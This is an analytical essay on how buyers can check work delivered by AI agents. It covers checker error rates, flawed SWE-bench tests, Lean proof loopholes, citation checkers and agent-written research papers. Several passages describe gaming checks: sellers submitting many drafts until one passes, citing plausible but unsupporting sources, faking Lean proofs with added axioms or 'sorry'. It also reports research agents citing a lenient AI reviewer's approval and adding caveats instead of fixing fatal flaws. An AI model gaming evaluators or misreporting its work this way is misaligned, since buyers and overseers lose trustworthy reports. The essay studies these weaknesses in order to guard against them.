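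An honest seller doesn't face this problem, because it can keep to a simple design that it knows is safe, but the evaluator has to check whatever is submitted. A buyer can shift the burden back to sellers by restricting what they may submit. As a commenter in the thread observed, many websites do this with their users. It's hard to verify that HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so these sites accept only a simpler format that leaves little room for harm. The buyer of the program could similarly forbid hidden dependencies between settings or limit the program to five settings, which allows only 32 combinations. With only five settings, though, the buyer would lose any features that need the other 35.

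Christiano's other answer was to use AI to look for faults. A security flaw may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, also argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people miss many bugs in a large code base, but can much more easily decide whether a line is a bug once a language model has flagged it. A buyer could pay an agent for each confirmed flaw, and the claims would be easy to check even though the whole program is hard to check.

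A participant in the thread asked how this process ends. A critic finds a flaw, the seller fixes it, and the critic looks again, until the critic reports nothing. The buyer then needs to know whether the program has no flaws left or the critic can't find the ones that remain. Wentworth added that if some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out, people would mostly fail to notice them, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano replied that one can look for harder and harder cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise. He had looked at some entries in a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and found the flaws fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once someone explained the trick. For software, carrying out the attack can also settle a dispute over whether a flaw is real.

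Christiano's argument is convincing for flaws that someone can demonstrate. A search by a capable critic lowers the rate of false accepts, perhaps by a lot, but the parties to the contract still have to decide how much searching to pay for. The market brief is harder to check because nobody can run an attack to prove that an argument about next year's demand is wrong.

### Measuring the gap in language models

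Language models allow a direct test of the asymmetry, because the same model can answer questions and judge answers. A useful measure is how much more accurate a system becomes if a checker filters several candidate answers than if the system answers once. Let p be the share of answers that are right on a single attempt, and let α and β again be the checker's rates of false accepts and false rejects. If the system picks at random from the accepted answers, then over a large number of candidates

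gap = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α) − p

If a checker accepts 30% of right answers (α) and 10% of wrong ones (β), a model that is right half the time improves to 75%, a gap of 25 points. A model that starts at 95% reaches 98%, because it had little room to improve. One that starts at 5% reaches only 14%, because the accepted wrong answers still outnumber the accepted right ones. The gap is zero if the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often. For example, a checker that accepts 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones would lower a model from 50% to 43%.

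*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this gain with 15 models, each of which both answered questions and checked answers. Fourteen were open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions all had definite answers, and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on general knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning. Every model answered every question 64 times. The checkers then judged eight answers from each set of 64, half right and half wrong where possible. They did not see the correct answer, and they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

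Three patterns emerged:

- Checkers recognised right answers more reliably on easy questions than on hard ones. Their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.
- Wrong answers from strong models were much harder to catch than wrong answers from weak ones.
- Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but the relationship was clearest at medium difficulty.

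A good checker can make up for a weak answerer. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, a model three times its size, shrank by 75.7%. But Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4o helped little, and no more than the far smaller checker Qwen2.5-7B, when the answerer was strong or when the questions were among the easiest or hardest.

The second pattern matters most for agent markets, because sellers keep improving. Suppose an older seller gets 40% of its jobs wrong and a check passes 20% of those failures. If the check also rejects 10% of good work, 13% of the accepted jobs are bad. A newer seller gets only 10% wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the check passes 60% of them. Now 7% of the accepted jobs are bad. The buyer is better off, mostly because the seller improved. The check costs the same, but it now reduces the share of bad jobs by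 less than a third, compared with about two-thirds before.

The models in this study are old, so its percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. The patterns may well still hold, since subtle mistakes are harder to spot than crude ones, whichever model makes them. The larger limitation is that every question had a known correct answer, and none of the answering models was trying to deceive the checker.

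### Recognising facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that people use one name for at least three different gaps. A computational gap is the kind that NP describes. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, as when you can't remember a name but can pick it from a list. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good writing and being able to produce it. Language models seem to have some of this gap too, since they can prefer a stronger model's output to their own, but there is no objective answer to measure it against.

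Davidson and colleagues measure the factual gap by comparing how often a model gives the right answer with how often it judges a proposed answer correctly. If only 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a model that approves everything judges 90% of them correctly. They therefore subtract the score a model would get by approving everything or rejecting everything, whichever is higher. Their measure for models that judge their own answers lacks this correction. A model that answers 5% of questions correctly and rejects all its own answers would judge 95% of them correctly, so it would appear to have a gap of 90 points even though it would never approve a right answer.

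In the main experiment, eight open models from four families were trained on sentences stating 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, which were invented so that no model could have seen them before. In general, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. With more training both abilities improved and the gap closed, except in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

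The researchers then rewrote the training sentences with new answers and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked, but as judges they accepted both the new one and the old one. This reversed the usual order, since the models were now better at answering than at checking. If someone offers such a model the current answer and the outdated one, it approves both and so is right only half the time.

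A model that evaluates the market brief could fail in this way. If a country raised a tariff from 5% to 8%, the evaluator might approve a brief that gives either figure. Such failures should be common because, as Davidson and colleagues note, new information seldom comes with an explicit retraction of the old. Having the evaluator look up the official schedule instead of relying on memory would fix this.

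The same study tested commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on real facts from 2002 to 2024: the S&P 500's closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise but not state better-documented facts, and could do both with the best-documented ones. So a model judging from memory has an advantage only on the middle range of facts, and a buyer cannot easily tell which facts these are.

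Checking is also harder when the wrong answers are plausible. In the study's example, it is easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London". Sellers who want to be paid for work they haven't done will offer plausible wrong answers.

### When the seller and the evaluator make the same mistakes

An evaluator built on the same model as the seller, or a closely related one, may share the seller's misconceptions. Zhou and colleagues mention a parallel 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that checking works particularly well when the checker comes from a different model family. This is consistent with related models making similar mistakes, but it doesn't show how often unrelated models also make similar mistakes.

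Even partial overlap between the seller's errors and the evaluator's can greatly increase the share of accepted work that is bad. Suppose a seller gets 20% of its jobs wrong, and an evaluator rejects 5% of good work. If the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the seller's and it passes 10% of bad jobs, fewer than 3% of the accepted jobs are bad. If half of the seller's errors instead come from a misconception the evaluator shares, the evaluator passes all of those and 10% of the rest. It then passes 55% of bad jobs, and nearly 13% of the accepted jobs are bad.

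More evaluators of the same kind don't help much. If three evaluators all have to approve a job, they let through one in a thousand bad jobs when their errors are independent, but half when they all share the misconception. Thirty evaluators that share it would also pass half.

Choosing a checker from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but companies train their models on much the same public text. If that text gives an outdated tariff in a hundred places and the new one in three, models from different families could all learn to accept the old rate. An official schedule, a calculation or a running program gives more independent evidence than another model's opinion.

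### The price and the seller's motive

AI can make the third premise harder to satisfy even as it makes work cheaper. Suppose a consultant charges $5,000 for a market brief and an analyst charges $400 to review it, adding 8% to the bill. If an agent writes a similar brief for $20 and the review still costs $400, the check costs twenty times as much as the work. The task hasn't changed, and checking may still take far less effort than a person would need to write the brief, but it isn't worth spending $400 to decide whether to release a $20 payment.

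The buyer might still want the review, because acting on bad advice could cost it millions. It would then be paying mainly for the analyst's judgement, and escrow would protect only the smallest part of the bill. AI reviewers could lower the cost, which would make their error rates and shared mistakes more important.

The fourth premise is about how those error rates hold up once money is at stake. Suppose an AI evaluator passes 30% of bad briefs when tested on ordinary mistakes. A seller who can run the same model privately can generate ten bad drafts and submit one that passes. If the evaluator's verdicts are independent, the seller has a 97% chance that at least one draft will pass. An evaluator's developer should therefore measure false accepts on work designed to pass, allowing as many private attempts as a seller could afford.

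Freivalds' check still works under these conditions because the seller has to commit to its answer before the evaluator makes its random choices. An evaluator of briefs could do the same by choosing at random, after delivery, which claims to trace to their sources. The contract could fix the full list of possible questions in advance and leave only the selection to chance, to protect the seller from questions made up to justify a refusal.

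The record conversion doesn't need this secrecy. The seller can study the comparison script freely, because all 50,000 records will match only if the seller converts them correctly.

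## Code, proofs and data: what a passed check shows

The standard examples of work that a program can judge are formal proofs, data conversions and software with tests. Each check runs quickly, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. But the program only tests the condition that somebody wrote down, and a buyer usually wants more than that.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

A software test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for an invoicing program might enter a price of $100 and a tax rate of 20%, and expect $120. If the code passes, the buyer knows that it gave the right total for that price and rate. The test doesn't show how the program handles a refund, whether it leaks customers' addresses, or whether another programmer could understand the code.

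SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, relies on such tests. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem without breaking what worked before.

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether the people who run such projects would accept the changes that pass. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer can merge or send back. The AI agents that wrote them used five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

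Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't reveal who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these 47, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. An agent with a raw rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

The agents' adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. If the adjusted rate is the true share of acceptable work, the tests passed about 36% of the unacceptable work.

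The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a plain fault. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Untidy code may not bother a buyer who needs a script to run once, but it will bother maintainers who expect to work on the code for ten years.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A buyer therefore can't rely on a single error rate for "code with tests", because the rate depends on who wrote the tests and how much they covered.

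The 24-point figure could be too high or too low. METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already part of their projects. In that case 68% overstates how often they accept good work from a stranger, and the true gap is smaller. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally expect a pull request to include tests. This made it easier for the agents' changes to be accepted, so the true gap could be larger.

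Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. A single attempt is fairly realistic for escrow, though. Once a seller submits work under ERC-8183, the evaluator can only complete or reject the job, so the seller has to make any revisions before submitting.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and later agents may do much better. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year, but the trend shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best of their time. The study is a poor guide to how today's agents perform, but it is better evidence about the tests. They left out much of what maintainers care about, and they won't cover more of it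 just because sellers improve.

### Tests that fail good work

A test can also be too strict. METR had the maintainers look at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 of the problems. The tests had rejected a valid change in only one of the 27. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much higher rate of faults. OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

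The two results are compatible. METR didn't choose its 31 changes at random, and an overly strict test doesn't harm a seller who happens to do what it requires. OpenAI looked where faulty tests were most likely. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

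About a third of the problems that OpenAI audited had tests tied to one way of writing the solution. One problem involves a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The task is to make the tool read Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The original solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description never mentions. A seller who solves the problem with a function called anything else fails with an import error before the tests run.

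Roughly another fifth of the problems had tests for things the description left out. One problem came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. Its description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the fix they had been asked for and still failed.

Both faults arise because somebody wrote the tests to confirm a solution that already existed. A buyer can avoid these faults by writing the tests before hiring anyone and stating in the contract every name and behaviour the tests rely on. The buyer could also show the seller the tests, but the seller could then write code that passes them and does little else.

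OpenAI's audit also found that models have seen many of the solutions in training, because the projects are public. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, although the description doesn't ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A remembered solution is as good as any other for a buyer that needs only that fix. But for a buyer that chooses sellers by their benchmark scores, the pass is little evidence that the seller could fix a fault in private code it has never seen.

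OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. Agents and a researcher then judged 200 broken, while teams of five engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. By then the best models passed 80.3% of it, so by that estimate at least a tenth of the problems were both broken and passed.

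The reviewers also reported tests that covered too little and let incomplete work through. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all the problems, and the engineers in 9.4%. The real share is probably higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that passes everything leaves no such records.

These tests were among the most closely studied in the field. Three engineers had screened every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. The tests an ordinary buyer attaches to a $50 job will have had much less scrutiny.

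### How much of the accepted work is right

By the earlier formula, the share of accepted work that is correct depends on how often sellers submit correct work, as well as on the test. Suppose a test passes all correct submissions and 5% of incorrect ones. If 10% of 1,000 submissions are correct, the test passes 100 correct ones and 45 incorrect ones, so 69% of the accepted work is correct. If 80% are correct, it passes 800 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones, and the share rises to 99%.

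The table adds a weaker test that passes 36% of wrong work, the rate implied by METR's figures.

| Submissions that are right | Accepted work that is right, if 5% of wrong work passes | Accepted work that is right, if 36% of wrong work passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 24% |
| 50% | 95% | 74% |
| 80% | 99% | 92% |

The weak test with good sellers does better than the strong test with poor ones.

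Letting sellers resubmit until something passes doesn't make a passed result more likely to be right. If 10% of attempts are right and the check accepts 5% of wrong ones, each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and accepted, a 4.5% chance of being wrong and accepted, and an 85.5% chance of being rejected. These odds are the same after every rejection, so it takes about seven attempts on average to get a pass, and the accepted attempt still has a 69% chance of being right.

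That calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be right, but some sellers can't do the job at all. Suppose 80 of 100 sellers deliver right work the first time, and the other 20 produce only wrong work, with each attempt having an independent 5% chance of passing the check. If the buyer allows one attempt each, 99% of the accepted work is right. If the buyer allows 20, about 13 of the 20 incapable sellers get paid, and the share of accepted work that is right drops to 86%.

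### What Lean guarantees

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more rigorously than code, since a software test covers only a handful of inputs. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a mathematical statement together with its proof. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms (the basic assumptions) and from results already proved. An accepted proof covers every case in the statement, even if there are infinitely many.

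The seller can be as dishonest as it likes, because the kernel doesn't rely on anything about how the seller found the proof. There are still ways to make a worthless file look like a proof, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, names the main ones:

- The seller can add an axiom of its own. From a false axiom it can prove anything.
- It can use a shortcut. The command `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and `native_decide` has Lean run a compiled program and trust the answer.
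- The formal statement may differ from the one the buyer had in mind.

A program can detect the first two. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, including the ones these shortcuts bring in, and an evaluator can reject any proof that uses a nonstandard axiom. Detecting the third requires somebody who understands what the buyer wanted.

Suppose a buyer wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. The formal statement should be that for every number n, there are two primes larger than n that differ by two. If the seller leaves out "larger than n", 3 and 5 are enough to prove the resulting statement. Lean will rightly accept the proof, since this weaker statement is true.

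That omission is easy to spot, but others aren't. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can look the same in Lean but mean something else. A statement may also depend on pages of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means.

The buyer can do most of this work in advance by writing the formal statement and putting it in the contract. The seller then supplies only the proof, and the evaluator confirms that the statement is unchanged and runs Lean to check the proof. If the seller also writes the statement, an expert has to read it before the buyer pays, but reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof.

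Turning an argument into Lean can also take substantial effort, even for an AI model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. In an escrow contract, the seller would do that work and include it in the price, and the buyer would only have to run the finished file.

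Without a formal version of a proof, the buyer again needs experts to check it. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had to be written in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such solutions is hard to establish without expert review. The company itself concluded only that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct.

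Even a formal proof of the right statement doesn't show that the result is new or that earlier work was properly credited. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A buyer paying for a new result, not just a true one, also needs someone to search the literature.

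### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results and offer a rare look at a large delivery that is only partly checked. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant.

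Only some of the mathematical results OpenAI released came with a Lean proof. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* counted about 300 formalised results a week after the release. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the repository's own figure of about 42% of the main results. OpenAI warned from the start that the unformalised results might contain errors.

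The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Lean catches this kind of mistake because the faulty step doesn't follow from the one before it.

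A buyer who had ordered the three withdrawn papers as separate jobs would have paid for three papers with the same mistake. When jobs build on one another, one error can affect several of them, so checking the step they share is worth more than checking any single paper.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Besides making the work more open, this would help readers judge the unverified proofs. As with software tests, the chance that a convincing but unverified proof is right depends on how often the model solves problems correctly.

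Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have helped readers who want to know which results are true, but they would still have had to work out which ones matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

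Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the writer asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". This assessment of one model's work by another needs checking as much as the proof does.

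A contract for a mathematical proof can set several conditions, each checked in a different way. A program can check whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, and a reader with some expertise can confirm that it is the statement the buyer meant. Finding out whether the result is new takes a literature search, and whether the explanation is good depends on who has to use it. A buyer who only needs to know that an encryption method has a certain property can pay once the first two conditions are met, but a university department that wants to build on the result also needs to consider the other two.

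### Checking 50,000 records

"We checked the data" can mean several things, even though data work looks simpler because the original records are available for comparison. The buyer of the record conversion could choose any of the checks in this table.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format: every field has the right type and length | A date in the name field, a postcode with a missing digit | A valid postcode that belongs to another customer |
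| Totals: the number of records and the sum of all balances match | Lost or duplicated records, a balance of $540 entered as $450 | Two customers' balances swapped |
| Sample: redo 300 random records and compare | Any kind of mistake, if it is common | Rare mistakes |
| Full comparison: a script redoes every record | Any departure from the script's rules | A mistake in the rules |

A format check is the easiest to run and the weakest, because a seller could fill all 50,000 records with invented customers and pass. It can also reject correct work. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which eight language models each did eight small jobs that required computing a document's hash with a software tool. All 64 attempts got the right hash from the tool, but only 55 of the final answers met the strict submission format, so the format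 check rejected 14% of the correct work. When the researchers added a rule that extracted the hash from the surrounding text without altering it, all 64 passed.

Comparing totals catches more errors, but errors can cancel out. If the seller's program shifts every balance down by one row and moves the last balance to the top, the sum stays the same but nearly every customer has the wrong balance. Comparing totals therefore detects missing data well but misplaced data poorly.

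A random sample would expose the shifted balances at once, but it is much less likely to catch rarer faults. If 1% of records are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%). If only 0.01% are bad, which is five records in this file, the chance falls to 3%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the buyer would have to redo about 22,500 records, close to half the file.

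Buyers can also read too much into a clean sample. If all 300 sampled records are correct, the buyer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the records in the file are wrong, but 1% of this file is 500 customers. That many errors would probably be acceptable in a mailing list, but not in a list of patients' allergies.

Sampling is useful even when a script can easily redo every record, because the script can contain the same mistake as the seller's work. If both misread the old status code 3 in the same way, for example, the full comparison will show a perfect match. A person could find the mistake by phoning ten customers chosen at random. If a quarter of the customers have that code, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten does.

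So a careful buyer would run the script on every record to catch rare slips, and have someone who knows the business look at a few records to catch misunderstandings. A misunderstanding that affects thousands of records shows up in a very small sample, so it's acceptable for that person to be slow and expensive.

### Putting the check inside the escrow

A good check protects the buyer only if the payment depends on it. Sun and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the published ERC-8183 contract, which they ran unchanged on a local version of Ethereum. The seller's job was again to deliver the hash of a document. For each of four documents, the researchers staged ten situations, among them bad submissions, good submissions and late verdicts, and compared three kinds of evaluator:

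| Evaluator | Bad work paid | Good work paid | Paid after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the evaluator's address decides | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| A program must validate the hash, but the operator has to start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| The seller can start the same program | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

In the first version, all 12 bad submissions got through because the researchers scripted the approvals. This shows that nothing in that contract stopped evaluators from approving bad work, but it doesn't estimate how often real evaluators cheat or make mistakes. Once payment required a valid hash, none of the 12 got through.

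That change did not help honest sellers, and half of the good work still went unpaid. The operator could no longer reject correct work outright, but if it didn't run the program before the deadline, the buyer got its money back. When the researchers let the seller run the program itself, all 16 good submissions were paid, though the seller had to run it before a rejection or refund.

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 64 answers from the language models. When the evaluator's address approved everything, the contract paid for all 64 jobs in which the researchers had replaced the hash. When the program decided instead and was open to the seller, the contract paid for none of those jobs. It paid for all 64 correct answers, even when the operator stayed silent.

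Hashes are among the easiest work to check, and a contract can check them by itself. The script that compares customer records runs outside the ledger, so somebody has to operate it. The buyer can guard against bad work by making payment depend on the script's result. To protect the seller as well, the contract has to give the seller a way to get the script run and its result delivered when the operator doesn't respond.

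## Research, writing and advice: what can be checked, and at what cost

Parts of a market brief are almost as cheap to check as customer records, though no script can judge the brief as a whole. Suppose the brief cites sources for 100 claims, lists 40 tariff rates and recommends that the company enter the country. As before, a consultant charges $5,000 for it and an agent charges $20.

### The brief, part by part

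The costs below are rough estimates, except for the $400, which is the analyst's fee from the earlier example. We price people's time at about $47 an hour, based on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, which valued 109 minutes of an expert's reviewing time at $86. We assume that an agent spends two or three cents to look up a tariff rate or read a source.

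| What the buyer wants to know | Who or what can check it | Rough cost | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited documents exist | A program | A few cents | The document may not support the claim |
| The 40 tariff rates match the official schedule | An agent | $1 | The seller may have looked up the wrong product |
| The sources support the 100 claims | An agent, or a person at five minutes a claim | $3, or $390 | The source may be mistaken |
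| Nothing important is missing | An agent that writes a second brief, and a person who spends an hour comparing the two | $67 | Both briefs may miss the same thing |
| The brief gives each fact the right weight | An experienced analyst | $400 | Another analyst may disagree |
| The recommendation suits this company | The company's owners | Their own time | Nobody else can repeat the check |

If agents do all the checks they can, the total cost is about $470, mostly for people's time. Without people, checking the documents, rates and sources costs about $4, a fifth of the agent's price. The cost rises steeply when the evaluator has to look for something that isn't in the document.

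### Links, quotations and sources

Invented sources are the easiest fault to catch. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten AI models and research agents. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of links were invented by this measure, depending on the model.

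Rao and colleagues then gave three models an 83-line program for testing links and let them correct their own answers. Confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three models, but the program couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Since this check costs so little, a competent seller will run it before delivering.

A program can also confirm that a quotation appears word for word in its source, but the quotation may still mislead if the seller has left out its context. Most claims in a brief are paraphrases, so somebody has to judge whether the source supports them.

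In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models answer research questions with citations, then used a language model to check each claim against the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the checker found support for only 39–77% of the claims.

More searching lowered the share of claims that passed. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% when it could make only two tool calls, such as web searches, to 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. A seller could therefore prove with cryptographic receipts that it ran 150 searches and still deliver a less accurate brief than a seller that ran two.

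These figures may overstate the failures. The checker marked uncertain claims as failures, and it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the writer may not have meant it to cover. Onweller and colleagues also cut pages to 5,000 characters when judging relevance. If the fact check used the same shortened pages, it would have missed any support further down.

Choices like these can change the result several times over. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled, and three of them had these error rates:

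| Checker | Unsupported claims it accepts | Supported claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a strict model that tests whether one text implies another | 3% | 75% |

If a contract releases the money only when at most 10% of the citations are unsupported, the same brief could pass with the first checker and fail with the third, so the contract has to name the checker as well as the threshold. Adding more checkers wouldn't settle whether the brief passes, because in a comparison of these three, 60–80% of the citations flagged by one were accepted by another.

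Goo and colleagues suggest using examples labelled by people to set a checker's threshold for flagging citations, so that it catches a chosen share of the unsupported ones. They set one checker to catch 90%, using examples in which the wrong passage was fairly easy to recognise. With the same threshold, it caught only 37% on harder examples, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. A dishonest seller would cite passages of this harder kind.

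Even with a perfect checker of this kind, the buyer wouldn't know whether the source itself is right. Goo and colleagues compared a checker's verdicts with the actual conclusions of medical studies and found that they matched hardly better than chance.

Errors also arise when several agents work on one brief, with one searching, another taking notes and a third writing. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced unsupported and badly cited statements through three such systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the agent that put the report together. Most were faulty citations, but roughly 31% were statements with no support in the agent's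 material.

The buyer can make the check easier by asking for the notes as well as the brief. The evaluator can then compare each sentence with the notes behind it, and each note with its source. These comparisons also help a seller find out which subcontractor made a mistake. Evaluators can still disagree, even on this narrow task. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic checker gave the same verdict as people on 76% of 50 sentences, and the people sometimes needed a third person to settle disagreements between them.

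### Research that nobody has done before

Research can fail to answer its question even when every citation is sound. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

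The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in the software around the model, which people had to do. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement. Both agents relied on data they had picked by hand or made artificially. One looked for signals inside a model that would reveal when its data had changed. It tried a few, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the experiments did fail.

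AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the experts firmly rejected. It also listed the fatal problems among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

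It's hard to say how good the stricter AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a program that rejects everything would have done just as well. A buyer would also need to know how often these reviewers reject good research, which can't be measured with two bad papers.

Kirgis and colleagues say that expert grading of this kind takes days. At $47 an hour, two eight-hour days would cost about $760, and machine-learning researchers probably charge more. The agents spent roughly $1,000 and $1,200 on the model, so the review would cost well over half of either amount.

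Conference reviewers spend less time on each paper, but their verdicts are hard to reproduce. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The second figure is higher because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, they both accept only 125, half of each committee's list.

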